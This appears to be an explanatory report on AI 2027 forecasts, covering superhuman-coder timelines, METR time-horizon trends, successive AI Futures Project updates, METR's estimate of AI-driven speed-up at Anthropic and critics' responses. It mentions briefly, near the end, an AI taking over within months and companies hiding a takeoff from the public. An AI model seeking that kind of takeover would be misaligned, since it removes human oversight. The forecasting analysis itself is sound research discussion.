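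The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster, because experiments still take time and people still choose them. Fivefold is still well above the twofold gain from instant coding and analysis in the ten-day research cycle. The difference comes from using chips better. A company could give all its chips to its most important project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. They also include smaller gains from running smaller experiments, catching bugs early and testing more variables at once, and they reduce the estimate because copies of one model share its blind spots. Multiplying these factors gives 5.8, which they lower to 5.

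The coder may still lack research taste. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its new programmers to build exercises that train this skill. A model might have to predict an experiment's result before it runs, or identify the most promising breakthroughs from the six months after the model's training data ends. The authors acknowledge that such exercises often have no reliable answer to check against. They estimate a 30% chance that closing the gap in research taste is a scientific problem that would take human researchers about five years to solve, and a 15% chance that there is no gap.

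The estimate of a 25-fold speed-up from a superhuman researcher has little data behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on two estimates, 26 and 24, and call the agreement surprising. But both include the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, which they based on a survey of eight friends at AI companies. A third method gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

### The curve behind March 2027

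AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman coder on METR's time horizons. The scenario starts with an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes that doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. Superhuman coding requires a horizon of slightly more than a year. Going from 30 minutes to a working year takes about 12 doublings. On this curve, those doublings take 23 months, which is March 2027 counting from the scenario's publication. If every doubling took four months, the same growth would take four years.

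The shrinking doubling times again add up to a finite total, just under 27 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal objected that this kind of curve had little justification. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted a few mistakes and paid titotal $500, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

Later measurements support titotal's view of the curve's shape. On AI 2027's curve, the doubling time should have fallen to little more than a month by November 2026, but METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If superhuman coding still arrives in 2027, the reason will probably be that it requires a shorter horizon than AI 2027 assumed.

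### Later dates, then earlier ones

The scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts from the start. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030 because they thought delays could be long. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

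In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting less help from agents that could do only some of the work. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also now expected the step from automated coding to superintelligence to take 1.5 and 2 years respectively, compared with nine months in the scenario.

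Events in 2025 seemed to justify the delay. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, they put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but the speed-up from AI itself had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario had been much more accurate on benchmarks and data centres than on this speed-up, which drives its takeoff. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

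The forecast dates moved earlier again two months later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought was required from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. About a third of the change therefore came from a new judgement about what automation requires, not from faster measured progress.

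By August the group had grown unhappy with relying on time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The predicted dates moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, still the most bullish member of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

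### The update of November 2026

METR's finding about Anthropic changed these forecasts within a week. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

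The revised forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The 2025 definition required AI to match the best human researcher while working 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company had human researchers. The new standard may be easier to meet, so the two forecasts are not strictly comparable.

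Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) explains that when the group reproduced the scenario's approximate trends in a model, the same speed-up arrived around April 2027. On that basis, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

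The lead appears smaller when measured against the scenario's own figures, which count only algorithmic progress, treated as about half of all progress. If the other half, from computing power, grows at its usual rate, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires an algorithmic speed-up of 2.4. OpenBrain's agents double the pace of algorithmic progress in late 2026 and triple it in January 2027, so METR's estimate would be only a month or two ahead of the scenario. That is still a large change from 17% of the predicted level in February.

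The update combines several methods, most of which put the superhuman researcher in 2027.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up further |
| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed correctly |
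| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | That growth keeps increasing steadily |
| Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 | AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November |

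The July and September dates come from the same method. The later one allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters.

The earliest date comes from filtering the AI Futures Model's simulations, which vary assumptions such as how quickly research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the runs selected on the November figure alone.

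These methods are far from independent, since most use measurements from Anthropic and several use the same acceleration. Their agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than six separate forecasts would be. Oddly, the latest date comes from the staff's own estimates of their speed, which critics consider much too high.

### If METR's estimate is wrong

METR's estimate could be wrong about how fast Anthropic is improving its models or how much of the improvement comes from AI. 新智元 notes that there is much less public evidence for AI's share than for the pace.

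Errors in the pace have a moderate effect on the simplest forecast. The table shows rough dates from the straight-line method, assuming research taste has improved in step with Anthropic's benchmark index since September 2026.

| True pace relative to the old rate | If the July 2027 version is right at 1.9 | If the September 2027 version is right at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
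| 1.9 | July 2027 | September 2027 |
| 1.4 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 1.0 | April 2028 | August 2028 |

Even without acceleration, a superhuman researcher would arrive in 2028 under the forecast. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on how good AI's research taste already is as on acceleration, and its estimate of that taste is hard to reconcile with the tests on open-ended research. The model that wrote the two rejected NeurIPS papers did not have a median researcher's judgement, although Anthropic's internal models in September were newer and may have been better.

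An error in the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration would affect the filtered model more, because the filter would have kept the wrong simulations. If AI's true speed-up was a factor of 1.2 or 1.3, as Kwa's figures for code output suggest, the August model was not badly wrong and there is much less reason to abandon its dates.

How much one estimate should change a forecast depends on how often such an estimate would be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it was not. A forecaster who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to 25%. If the 10% were only 2%, the forecaster should raise it to 63%. Lifland and colleagues instead looked mainly for faults in their model, which is reasonable if the 4% was a mistake, but they reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

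In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. He now calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments would alone have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

Redwood Research estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic's researchers worked seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of them than give up its AI, because speeding everyone up is worth more than hiring more people, who get in each other's way. By the same method, the answers to OpenAI's staff survey imply that researchers work only 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. But the survey compared the latest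 models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it omits any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided, and Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher.

His other evidence is that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on benchmarks. DeepMind's own figures for research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI help with research were already decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind.

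### What other researchers expect

METR's finding also persuaded people outside the AI Futures Project, though few went as far as the project did. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the default. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

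In August and September 2025, before this wave of revisions, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a path much like the scenario's, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then at AI research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

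The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. The team invited 182 people, some of whom it found by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion". It also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant a self-sustaining process that produces exponential growth, which is a lower bar than faster-than-exponential growth.

The interviews add a reason the public might notice a takeoff late. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research models to themselves, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. Some argued that a company short of chips gains more by using them for its own research than by serving customers. Others replied that companies can't afford to hold products back because they need revenue to keep raising money. If companies or governments do keep their best models to themselves, even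 people who understand exponential growth could miss a takeoff, because they would be looking at older models.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the same month. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, with better models arriving faster than useful products, and products arriving faster than people and institutions can adapt to them. They expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

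AI has so far had no large effect on output or employment, which fits their expectations better than it fits a sudden takeoff. Revenue fits their account less well. When its authors graded *AI 2027*, leading AI companies were earning about 80% of the revenue it had predicted, and their revenue has since exceeded the prediction.

Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop a takeoff inside an AI company. OpenAI's researchers adopted agents within months, without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change. But slow adoption elsewhere could delay the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slow progress often doubt this step, because AI may need data from work outside AI research. METR's finding about Anthropic provides no evidence on whether AI needs that data.

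In a joint statement in late 2025, the two camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being one if it reached that point soon. They disagree about how likely it is to get there soon. Kapoor has since co-authored an experiment that tests part of this question, in which agents showed poor judgement on open-ended research. *AI 2027* allows about five months between superhuman coding and superhuman research. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether judgement is catching up with coding ability anywhere near that quickly.
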